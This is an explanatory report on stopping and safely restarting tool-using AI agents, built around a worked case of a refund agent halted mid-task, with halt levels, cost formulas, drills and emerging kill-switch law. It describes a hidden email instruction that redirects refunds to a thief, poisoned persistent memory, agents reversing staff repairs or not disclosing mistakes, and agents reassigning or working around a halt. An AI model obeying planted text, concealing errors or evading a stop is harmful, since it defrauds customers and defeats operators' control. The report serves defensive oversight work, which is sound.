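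Cheng and colleagues also tried labelling the solution as wrong. Accuracy still fell on most tests, and in a number puzzle the models' new attempts still had a similar structure to the rejected one. If a company restarts an agent with its old plan and the message "this plan was wrong", the agent may produce a similar plan.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses when nobody pointed out the error. The researchers inserted a wrong answer as the model's own previous reply and asked the same question again. Across a group of models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6, performance fell by 38% on spatial maths problems and 40% on coding problems. The missing warning and the choice of models may each explain part of the difference from Cheng and colleagues' results, since the group also included GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering.

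The harm seems to come from a few bad passages in the old text. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated Laban's set-up with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed 2,973 of the conversations, replacing every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged", and the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also picked 237 conversations in which the model had clearly done worse than with complete instructions, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of these, replacing a single reply improved the result. Some of that improvement may come from giving the model another attempt, although a control with one of the models showed a benefit beyond this.

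*ToolTurns* (2026) reports that, as a tool-using agent, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups. But the automatic judge had no access to earlier tool results, so it may have marked some correct follow-ups as wrong.

### Mistakes that are still in place

After a halt, an agent may have to deal with damage it has done, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) came closest to testing this in *SecondChance*. They collected 129 mistakes that agents had made on their own in simulated tasks, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. They restored the conversation and the simulated system to the moment after each mistake, and let 12 models continue from there. A full recovery meant undoing the mistake, finishing the task and, where there was a user, telling them about the mistake.

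The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs. Telling it that an earlier action was wrong made no real difference (15%), and neither did telling it which action (16%). Describing the damage and advising it on repairs raised the rate to 27%. The average across all models was 2% without help and 5% with the description and repair advice.

These rates include 15 mistakes that nobody could have fixed and 57 for which the researchers found no fix. Even with a repair plan, the best model in the two environments where GPT-6.1-sol ran recovered from only 54% of the mistakes with a known fix. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, and several were small, so the averages are weak evidence of how the best agents now on sale would perform.

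Several results suggest that a halted agent can't be relied on to clean up after itself when it is given its old conversation. In tasks with a simulated user and no repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the mistake in 74% of runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%. Completing the task was also poor evidence that the agent had repaired the mistake. In one environment, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left mistakes in place, including a duplicate payment.

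Staff can more safely repair the damage before the restart, but the agent may still reverse the repair. When the researchers corrected the mistake themselves before handing over, agents undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. Staff should therefore leave the restarted agent a clear note of what they changed and why, and for important repairs the harness should block any change to the repaired record.

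### Planted text in persistent memory

If the invoice agent saved "supplier now uses this account" to persistent memory after reading a forged email, the note can come back in later runs and look like something the agent learned for itself.

The usual remedy is to restore the memory from an earlier copy. *ElephantAgent* (2026) describes a system that can prove a copy hasn't been tampered with, but notes that this doesn't show when the first bad entry was made. That entry may be much older than the halt, so the restored copy may still contain it. Restoring an even older copy loses legitimate updates. For example, if a supplier changed banks last week, the restored agent could send money to a closed account.

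Staff can limit both problems by restoring a copy of the memory that clearly predates the contamination, then adding back later notes one at a time after confirming each from a source other than the agent. Checking a large memory this way takes a while, so they should begin with notes that affect payments, permissions or contacts.

### What clearing takes away

Clearing everything and starting the agent afresh removes old text that could cause harm in many ways. But the new agent has the same model, tools and inputs as the old one, and it has no record of what went wrong.

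First, clearing working memory can erase prohibitions. A clerk may have told the agent in conversation not to pay a supplier until a dispute is resolved. If that instruction isn't recorded anywhere else, clearing removes it, just as compaction removed Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw.

Clearing working memory also erases the record of why the agent was halted. If the cause was a wrong figure in an exchange-rate table, the new agent will use the same table.

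The record of finished work also disappears. Suppose the agent had paid 30 of 50 invoices, but the accounts database marks invoices as paid only overnight. A fresh agent that checks the database an hour after the halt finds 50 unpaid invoices and starts again from the first one. Without idempotency keys, the bank could pay 30 of them twice.

The harness can avoid these losses by keeping the important facts outside the conversation. *StateM* (2026) describes a system that stores an agent's current phase, its earlier steps, the checks it still has to pass and the evidence it has gathered. After a restart, the agent can look these up without rereading a long transcript. The system can't recover information that wasn't saved or automatically reverse what the agent did elsewhere.

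*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests a practical test. An engineer stops a run after several steps, deletes nothing, and starts a replacement that has only the stored records. The replacement should be able to tell which work is finished, which is pending and which has an uncertain outcome. In a harder version, the engineer kills the worker just after an outside action succeeds and before the record of it is saved. The replacement may return a recorded result, bring the outside system to the same final state, or stop and report that the outcome is unknown. It must not assume that the action succeeded or failed.

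### What has to come back word for word

Joshi's rules for compaction apply equally well to restarts, because in both cases a shorter text replaces a longer one. He wants three things to survive any number of summaries:

1. The standing rules, which the harness copies again from their source and not from the last summary.
2. The messages that people typed, word for word, up to a size limit.
3. Facts that the harness measured for itself, such as changed files, open tasks and failing commands.

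The exceptions he found are easy to overlook. When a person makes a decision by clicking a button, such as "reject" on a suspicious payment, the harness may store it as a tool result, and a rule that preserves typed messages then drops it. Instructions from a tool server that connected late may also disappear, and a list of changed files may come back empty after a restart. One very long pasted message can use up the whole size limit.

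To test these rules, Joshi proposes running a deliberately bad summariser three times in a row and comparing what remains with the original rules and messages.

Two of the rules need adjusting after a halt. Restoring typed messages would bring back old permissions, such as "pay everything in this folder today", along with the prohibitions. The harness should show when each message was written and mark approvals that no longer apply. The standing rules should come from a copy the agent could not edit, since a contaminated agent may have changed its own rules file.

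### Four ways to restart

A harness can give the restarted agent its full old context, a trimmed version, a summary written by the model, or a fresh context that the harness builds from its logs and new lookups.

| Restart | Failures it prevents | Failures it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | Forgotten prohibitions; repeating work that the conversation records | Acting on old facts and lapsed approvals; continuing the stopped plan; repeating mistakes; obeying planted text |
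| Trimmed context | Harm from the passages that someone has found and removed | Harm from passages that nobody found, or from conclusions based on removed text; gaps in the record of finished work |
| Summary by the model | Some distraction from old detail | Lost prohibitions; errors restated as facts, with no source to check them against |
| Fresh context from logs and new lookups | Old facts, plans, mistakes and planted text carried over in the conversation | Repeating work missing from the logs; meeting planted text again at its source; losing the reasons for earlier choices |

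After a brief false alarm, restoring the full context is reasonable if the harness can confirm that nothing relevant has changed, and the agent can then continue where it left off. After an attack, restoring the full context is the worst choice because it also restores the attacker's text.

Trimming works well if staff know which passage caused the trouble, but often they won't. Li and colleagues could identify the harmful replies only by replaying each conversation many times. A cruder method is to remove all of the model's earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that this restored part of the accuracy that models lose in multi-message maths problems, where a detail invented early could spread through later turns. But an agent's earlier replies include its tool calls, so removing them also removes the evidence that it has paid an invoice. As a compromise, Joshi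 mentions that some harnesses could replace each old tool result with one line saying what ran and how it ended. This keeps the record of actions but removes emails and web pages that may contain planted text.

Having the halted model summarize its own context is convenient, but it would be choosing what to keep from contaminated text when its judgement is already in doubt. When Cheng and colleagues had models rewrite or filter wrong solutions before retrying a problem, accuracy improved but stayed below that of a clean start. Using a different model removes one source of bias, but planted text could still affect the summary. Fixed headings and exact quotations of any prohibitions make omissions easier to spot. Staff should compare the summary with the harness's log before any agent acts on it.

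Fresh context is the best default after a serious halt. For the invoice agent, it might contain the task as restated by a person, the standing rules, the reason for the halt, a list of payments the bank has confirmed, and new lookups with the time of each. The entry for invoice 1042 might read "payment sent at 14:03, outcome unknown, do not repeat until the bank confirms". The restated task should leave out any supplier under investigation, and staff should quarantine the forged email before the new lookups run so that they don't return it.

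Laban and colleagues' result supports this approach, since GPT-4o did much better with the details in a new conversation than at the end of the old one. But the experiment used a complete list of details, and real logs are rarely complete. A log may show that the agent chose one supplier over another but not why, so the new agent may spend time on options that the old one had already ruled out. This wasted time usually does much less harm than a second wrong payment.

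A log that omits finished payments is the larger problem, because the agent will treat them as work still to do. If the company has no reliable log, a clerk has to use the bank's records and the old conversation to list the finished payments before a new agent starts.

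## The order of a halt and the conditions for restart

A company may have a stop control, a read-only account, a list of credentials to revoke and a procedure for clearing memory, and still do damage by using them in the wrong order. This order works for most halts:

1. **Block new calls.** The harness refuses every tool call it hasn't started, sends the model no more requests and saves the stop order to disk. It also alerts whoever is on duty.
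2. **Settle calls in flight.** The harness waits a fixed time for replies to the calls it has already sent. A separate program then looks up any that got no reply.
3. **Reduce or revoke access.** The agent keeps only its lookups, or loses its credentials altogether.
4. **Copy and seal the state.** Investigators get a sealed copy of the transcripts, checkpoints, queues and memory files.
5. **Clear the memory.** The harness drops the old conversation, and staff quarantine any persistent memory the agent may have contaminated.
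6. **Report.** Staff write down what the agent did, what it had left to do and which outcomes nobody knows yet.
7. **Wait for a person.** No timer, reboot or quiet spell restarts the agent.

Each step leaves intact what the later ones need, and swapping two of them can cause new damage.

If staff start settling calls before they block new ones, they can't catch up. An agent that issues ten refunds a minute will issue 30 more in the three minutes a clerk takes to look up two.

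Revoking the agent's access before settling its pending calls can leave a transfer half-finished and the harness unable to check its status with the bank. A lookup program with its own read-only login can still check the transfer, but it can't complete it. If a thief may have a copy of the agent's credentials, the company should revoke them first and accept some unknown outcomes, because the thief can start new payments while they still work. In other cases, the company can settle calls first, with a limit of about a minute so that one slow reply doesn't hold up the revocation.

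Copying a large memory store can take many minutes. If the agent's credentials still work during that time, a script it left running can keep making changes, and the copy may mix files from before and after a change. It is therefore safer to revoke the credentials before copying, but staff first have to copy anything they can read only with the agent's own login.

Clearing the agent's working memory before copying it is the hardest mistake to repair, because the conversation may contain the only remaining copy of the email that misled the agent. A helper that still has write access can also put the bad note back into persistent memory, so clearing before revoking that access is a mistake too, less serious but easy to miss.

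A report sent too early can spread errors. If the agent has 37 confirmed refunds and two refund requests with no reply, a report of "39 refunds issued" may lead support staff to tell a customer that money is on its way when it isn't. The first alert should therefore include only the fact that someone has ordered a stop.

The report should also leave out text that the agent wrote. The UK AI Security Institute takes this precaution in Inspect, its software for testing AI models. According to the institute's *Control Channel*, by default the commands for watching a test show times, counts and tool names and withhold the tested agent's words, because those words could carry planted instructions to a language model that monitors the test. A halt report can likewise list tool calls and their outcomes and leave the agent's account in the sealed copy.

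### Four levels of halt

Some halts need only the first step, while others need every step at full strength. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, whom Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, interviewed, describes a kill switch as a collection of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade an AI system". For an agent with tools, four levels cover most needs:

| Level | What it blocks | What keeps working | How the agent comes back |
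|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | New tool calls and requests to the model | Credentials, working memory and calls in flight | An authorised person resumes it |
| Read-only | Every write by the agent, and traffic to outside sites | Lookups through a restricted account | Staff restore write access after a check |
| Cut-off | All the agent's tools, credentials and queued work | The harness, its log and the lookup program | New credentials and usually a fresh context |
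| Kill | The same as a cut-off, and it ends the harness and every process it started | The log on disk and the lookup program | A full restart from saved records |

A kill has to include a cut-off because credentials stay valid after the process ends. If a payment is in progress, a kill can be worse than a cut-off alone, since the harness can no longer record the reply. A kill should wait until staff have copied the state, unless the harness itself is faulty or under someone else's control.

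A pause, which resembles a category 2 stop, suits only the few minutes in which someone decides whether an alarm is real.

Inspect's drain, pause and cancel commands differ mainly in what they do to samples already running. A sample is one test item, such as an agent working on a single problem.

| Inspect command | Samples that haven't started | Samples already running | Can the operator undo it? |
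|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | Dropped from this run | Finish normally | No |
| Pause | Wait | Finish normally | Yes |
| Pause with *--now* | Wait | Stop before their next request to the model | Yes |
| Cancel | Dropped from this run | Stop at once if the code allows it | No, though a later run can redo the work |

Drain is for planned shutdowns. AISI points out that it lets an hour-long sample run to the end, so a drained refund agent would pay every remaining customer. An ordinary pause would have the same result, because it only keeps new samples from starting.

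Pausing with *--now* comes closest to the pause level in the first table, but it's slightly weaker because it holds a sample only at the next request to the model. Tool calls in the model's last reply can still run, so an agent with access to money also needs the check before each tool call.

Inspect's cancel command comes closest to a kill, but it only sends the code a stop request and can't force it to stop. AISI warns that code in a separate thread may never detect the request, the same weakness that Khan found in agent frameworks. The operator then sees that the call is still running with a cancellation pending, and may have to kill the process. Even then, Inspect can show what was running when the process died, because it reads a trace file kept on disk for each of the last ten runs. A production harness would benefit from copying this feature.

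None of these commands makes an agent read-only or revokes its credentials. That is reasonable for a testing tool, since tested agents usually work in sandboxes. A company that used the commands on a live agent would have to add both middle levels itself.

Two details of Inspect could cause trouble in an emergency. If an operator cancels one stuck tool call, the model receives an ordinary timeout message and carries on, perhaps by repeating the call. Also, an ordinary pause given after a pause with *--now* replaces it and releases the samples it was holding, so a second operator could set the agent going again by accident. Inspect handles drain and cancel more safely, because a stronger order overrides a weaker one but not the reverse.

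### A halt in the middle of 120 refunds

Suppose a shop has recalled a faulty heater, and its agent is refunding 120 customers €100 each by bank transfer, at ten refunds a minute. A monitor detects that the last few transfers have all gone to the same account and halts the agent. By then the bank has confirmed 37 refunds, two more have been sent but not confirmed, and the agent hasn't started the other 81.

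If the harness checks for a stop before every call, those 81 refunds stay unsent. Suppose instead that the shop could only block the model's replies, and that blocking them took 35 seconds (the delay OpenAI reports for Control Room). At ten refunds a minute, about six more would start, costing another €600.

A leftover script would be much worse. If the agent had written a program to send the refunds and that program held a token valid for another 15 minutes, it would finish all 81 in just over eight minutes, even after the harness had stopped. Revoking the token at the bank would stop it, as would an external gate that every transfer has to pass.

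Here the harness blocks the next call, and staff move on to the two refunds in flight. The agent starts ten refunds a minute and has two in flight on average, so replies must take about 12 seconds on average, and a one-minute wait is generous. Within that minute, the bank confirms one refund but doesn't reply about the other. The shop then cuts off the agent's access, and the lookup program looks up the unconfirmed refund at the bank using the idempotency key in the log. The bank has no record of it, so the outcome stays unknown.

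The sealed transcript shows the cause. A customer's email contained a hidden instruction to send "all remaining refunds" to a new account, and the agent had obeyed it since refund 33. Staff can now sort all 120:

| State of the refund | Number | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, paid to the customer | 32 | Nothing |
| Confirmed, paid to the wrong account | 6 | Ask the bank to recover the money, and pay the customer |
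| Sent to the wrong account, outcome unknown | 1 | Ask the bank to block the order, and pay the customer |
| Never started | 81 | Pay the customer |

The shop still owes 88 refunds and has up to €700 to recover. If it counted confirmed transfers instead of checking where they went, it would conclude that 38 customers had their money, and the six who didn't would hear nothing until they complained.

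After an ordinary fault, staff would resend the refund order with the unknown outcome, using its old key. Here that order names the thief's account, so resending it would complete the theft. Staff can't reuse the keys from the six wrong transfers either, because the bank would treat the new orders as repeats. All seven customers need new orders with new keys. None of them has to wait for the bank to trace the old transfers, because those would pay the thief, not the customers.

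Staff then clear the conversation, remove the email from the inbox the agent reads, and search its persistent memory for the thief's account number. The report can be short and consist mainly of the table, the cause and the one outcome still unknown.

### Choosing the level

The shop's monitor had strong evidence. Most alarms are less certain, and stopping a healthy agent also costs money. A simple comparison of costs is to halt when

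*p* × *H* × *r* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *H* is the harm still to come, *r* is the share of that harm the halt would prevent, and *C* is the loss the halt would cause.

Suppose €10,000 is at stake, roughly €8,000 from wrong refunds and €2,000 from a leak of customer data. A full stop prevents all of these losses but costs €1,000 because staff have to take over the agent's work. It is worthwhile when *p* is above 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 10%. A read-only stop costs only €100 because the agent can still answer customers' questions. It prevents the wrong refunds but not the leak, so *r* is 80%, and it is worthwhile when *p* is above 100 ÷ 8,000, or 1.25%.

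A full stop is not automatically the better choice once it passes 10%. The table shows what the shop gains on average from each level:

| Chance that the alarm is real | Read-only | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −€20 | −€900 |
| 5% | €300 | −€500 |
| 10% | €700 | €0 |
| 45% | €3,500 | €3,500 |
| 90% | €7,100 | €8,000 |

Between 1.25% and 45%, read-only is the best option. Above 45%, a full stop is worth its extra €900 cost because it can prevent an extra €2,000 of harm.

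Many ordinary alarms fall in this range because real failures are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 goes wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of those but raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy runs. In 100,000 runs it would raise 90 real alarms and 999 false ones, so any one alarm has about an 8% chance of being real. That justifies a read-only stop but not a full cut-off. A second piece of evidence, such as five transfers in a row to the same account, makes a real failure much more likely and justifies the cut-off.

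The result depends on what the agent can read. If leaks made up half of the harm, read-only mode would prevent only 50% of it, and a full stop would become the better choice at 18% instead of 45%. This is why a suspected attack on an agent with sensitive data calls for a cut-off even before it is confirmed.

The formula also assumes that the decision takes no time. At ten wrong refunds a minute, the shop loses €1,000 for every minute that someone spends deciding. Pausing the agent for five minutes usually costs very little, so the monitor should pause it first and let a person choose the level afterwards. The exception is a task in which even a short pause does damage, such as moving a database while the shop is closed. A single figure for *C* is therefore inadequate, because the cost of stopping depends on when the agent is stopped.

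An average also gives a 1% chance of losing €1 million the same weight as a certain loss of €10,000. A small shop could absorb a €10,000 loss but might close after losing €1 million, so it should halt the agent sooner than the formula suggests when the possible harm is very large or irreversible. Frequent false alarms are also harmful, because staff learn to dismiss them.

The formula also doesn't show who bears the losses. The operator bears most of the losses from a halt, while customers or strangers may bear much of the harm if the agent keeps running. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that incentives work against using a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because shutting down disrupts operations and weakens a company's competitive position. A company can counter this by setting the levels and thresholds before the agent starts work,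 and by letting the person on duty halt the agent without asking the manager whose targets depend on it.

### Restarting the agent

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machines, also requires that resetting the stop device permit a restart but not start the machine. Lifting an agent's stop order should likewise leave the agent idle until a person gives it a task.

AISI notes that Inspect keeps a pause only in the program's memory, so a process that restarts is no longer paused. Inspect's users restart processes on purpose and know that this clears the pause, but a production harness has to read the saved stop order before it does anything else after a restart.

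Another feature of Inspect worth copying is that an operator can pause a task, a model or the whole process, and resuming one never cancels a pause on another. Suppose an engineer pauses the refund agent to fix a server while a fraud investigator has halted it for a different reason. The agent should stay halted when the engineer lifts the first pause, but with a single on/off switch it would restart.

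Before anyone gives a halted agent work again, the company should be able to confirm that:

- staff know the cause and have removed it, or have taken away the tool through which it did harm;
- every call in flight has a known outcome, or the harness refuses to repeat it;
- the agent has new credentials, and the old ones no longer work;
- staff have built its context in a way that suits the cause of the halt;
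- the stop control still works;
- a named person who did not cause the problem has approved the restart.

The first condition is the hardest to meet because a company may never find out why a model did something. In that case, it can restart the agent with fewer permissions. The shop could let the agent prepare the 88 refunds and have a clerk release each one. At 20 seconds per refund, that takes about half an hour, so for a job of this size the clerk might as well handle the refunds without the agent.

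In this case the shop knows the cause. Removing the email isn't enough, because another customer could send one like it. The shop therefore changes the refund tool so that the model supplies only an order number and the harness takes the bank account from the customer's record. A program, not the agent, produces the list of 88 refunds from the orders database and the bank's confirmations.

The agent then starts with five refunds, and a clerk checks with the bank that the money went to the right people. The agent issues the other 83 at two a minute instead of ten. This takes about 42 minutes instead of eight, which is acceptable when nobody is in a hurry, and a stop that arrived 35 seconds late would let only one more refund start.

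Most of this is unnecessary after a false alarm. If the agent was only paused and the harness confirms that nothing relevant has changed, an authorised person can resume it within minutes. If every restart took a day of paperwork, staff would become reluctant to order a halt.

### Agents that depend on the halted one

Other agents in the shop may rely on the refund agent, such as one that updates customers on their refunds, one that does the bookkeeping, and one that assigns work. If nobody tells them about the halt, the agent that updates customers may promise refunds that won't arrive.

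The coordinating agent is the most dangerous of these. When it gets no reply, it may conclude that the refund agent has crashed and give the 81 remaining refunds to another agent that has its own credentials. That agent may read the same email and pay the same thief, so the stop order must apply to the task as well as the agent. Inspect, for example, doesn't retry a task in a larger set after an operator cancels it. Cancelling a failed task that is waiting for another attempt also cancels that attempt.

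Other agents need a reply that their harnesses can recognise, such as "halted by an operator, do not retry or reassign". Their harnesses should act on it without leaving the decision to the model, which might try to work around the halt.

Waiting causes problems too. In Inspect, pausing a model with *--now* also delays other tasks that use the model, for instance to grade answers. A sample's overall time limit keeps running while the sample waits, so the pause alone can make it fail. Similarly, an agent that depends on the refund agent may reach its own deadline during a halt and report a failure that never happened. Pausing both agents prevents this, provided the dependent agent's deadline stops as well.

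It helps to restart the agents in the reverse order of the workflow. The bookkeeping agent starts first so that it can record refunds, followed by the refund agent and then the coordinating agent. If customers sent three requests a minute during a two-hour halt, 360 requests are waiting. The coordinating agent should release them gradually so that the refund agent doesn't get its largest workload just after the restart, when staff trust it least.

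### Drills

A drill should include a case where the automatic stop does nothing, as happened in the OpenAI incident that Stan reported, and should measure how long people take to notice.

The shop could run a drill with a copy of its agent and a simulated bank that delays some replies and loses others. The person running it would start 120 false refunds and trigger an alarm without warning the clerk on duty. The drill passes if:

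- the simulated bank receives no new orders after the time limit for the stop;
- the clerk correctly sorts every refund by its outcome;
- the agent stays halted when someone restarts its server;
- staff can restart the agent and finish the job without paying anyone twice.

The evidence for the first point has to come from the bank's records, not from a control panel. Inspect offers a dry run for most of its commands, which shows what a command would affect. This helps an operator avoid stopping the wrong task, but it doesn't test whether the stop works.

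A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop will work in an emergency. If a stop fails with probability *q* each time, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Even if *q* were 22%, 12 monthly drills would all succeed about 5% of the time. For a year of daily tests, the corresponding value of *q* is 0.8%. A program can test the block every day against the simulated bank, and the company can run drills with people a few times a year. Both figures assume that the tests resemble a real emergency, so it's worth running some drills at night, with a clerk who has never done one and with the login service switched off.

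Drills also correct the estimated cost of a full stop. If a stop turns out to cost €300 instead of €1,000, it is worth the cost once the chance of real harm reaches 3%, and the shop can use it much more readily.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act is the clearest law on this subject. Article 14, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

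This duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and is now in force, amended the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that it delays Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which contain Article 14 and the duties to keep logs. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

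The Act doesn't define "safe state". It doesn't specify whether a halted agent may still run lookups, how soon its credentials must stop working or what should happen to its memory. The provider has to decide these points for each system. Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the shop's refund agent.

California has so far only considered requiring companies to have a "kill switch" for frontier models. *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, told a state agency to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The agency was to consider a kill switch that an independent organisation would continually check. The order doesn't mention safe states, tools or an agent's memory.

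The recommendations came out on 18 November. They would require companies to have verified procedures for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would use this power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Developers would also have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days. None of this is law yet, but legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on shutdown powers.

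Members of Congress have introduced several federal bills:

| Bill | What it would do | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers able to throttle, suspend or shut down advanced AI, and let the Homeland Security secretary order it | Introduced in the House in July, in committee in mid-September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Require a shutdown control but leave it with the companies | Blocked in the Senate in September, introduced in the House on 24 September |
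| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have the standards agency NIST write standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents | Introduced in the House on 15 September |

All three were still proposals in early October, when *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) described them. The graded levels suggested by "throttle, suspend or shut down" would apply to a developer's model. As their sponsors and the press describe them, the first two bills concern whether someone can stop a model, not what state a customer's agent should be in afterwards. The Stop Rogue AI Act seems most likely to lead to a definition that covers tools and memory, because NIST would be writing about agents.

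A government-ordered shutdown of a model could leave many agents in an unsafe state. If an official ordered a company to switch off a model immediately, every customer's agent built on it would stop choosing actions at the same time, some partway through a transfer or a database move. McEachran warns that a kill switch could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. The shop would need a harness that can record replies, look up missing refunds and give a clerk an accurate list while the model is unavailable.
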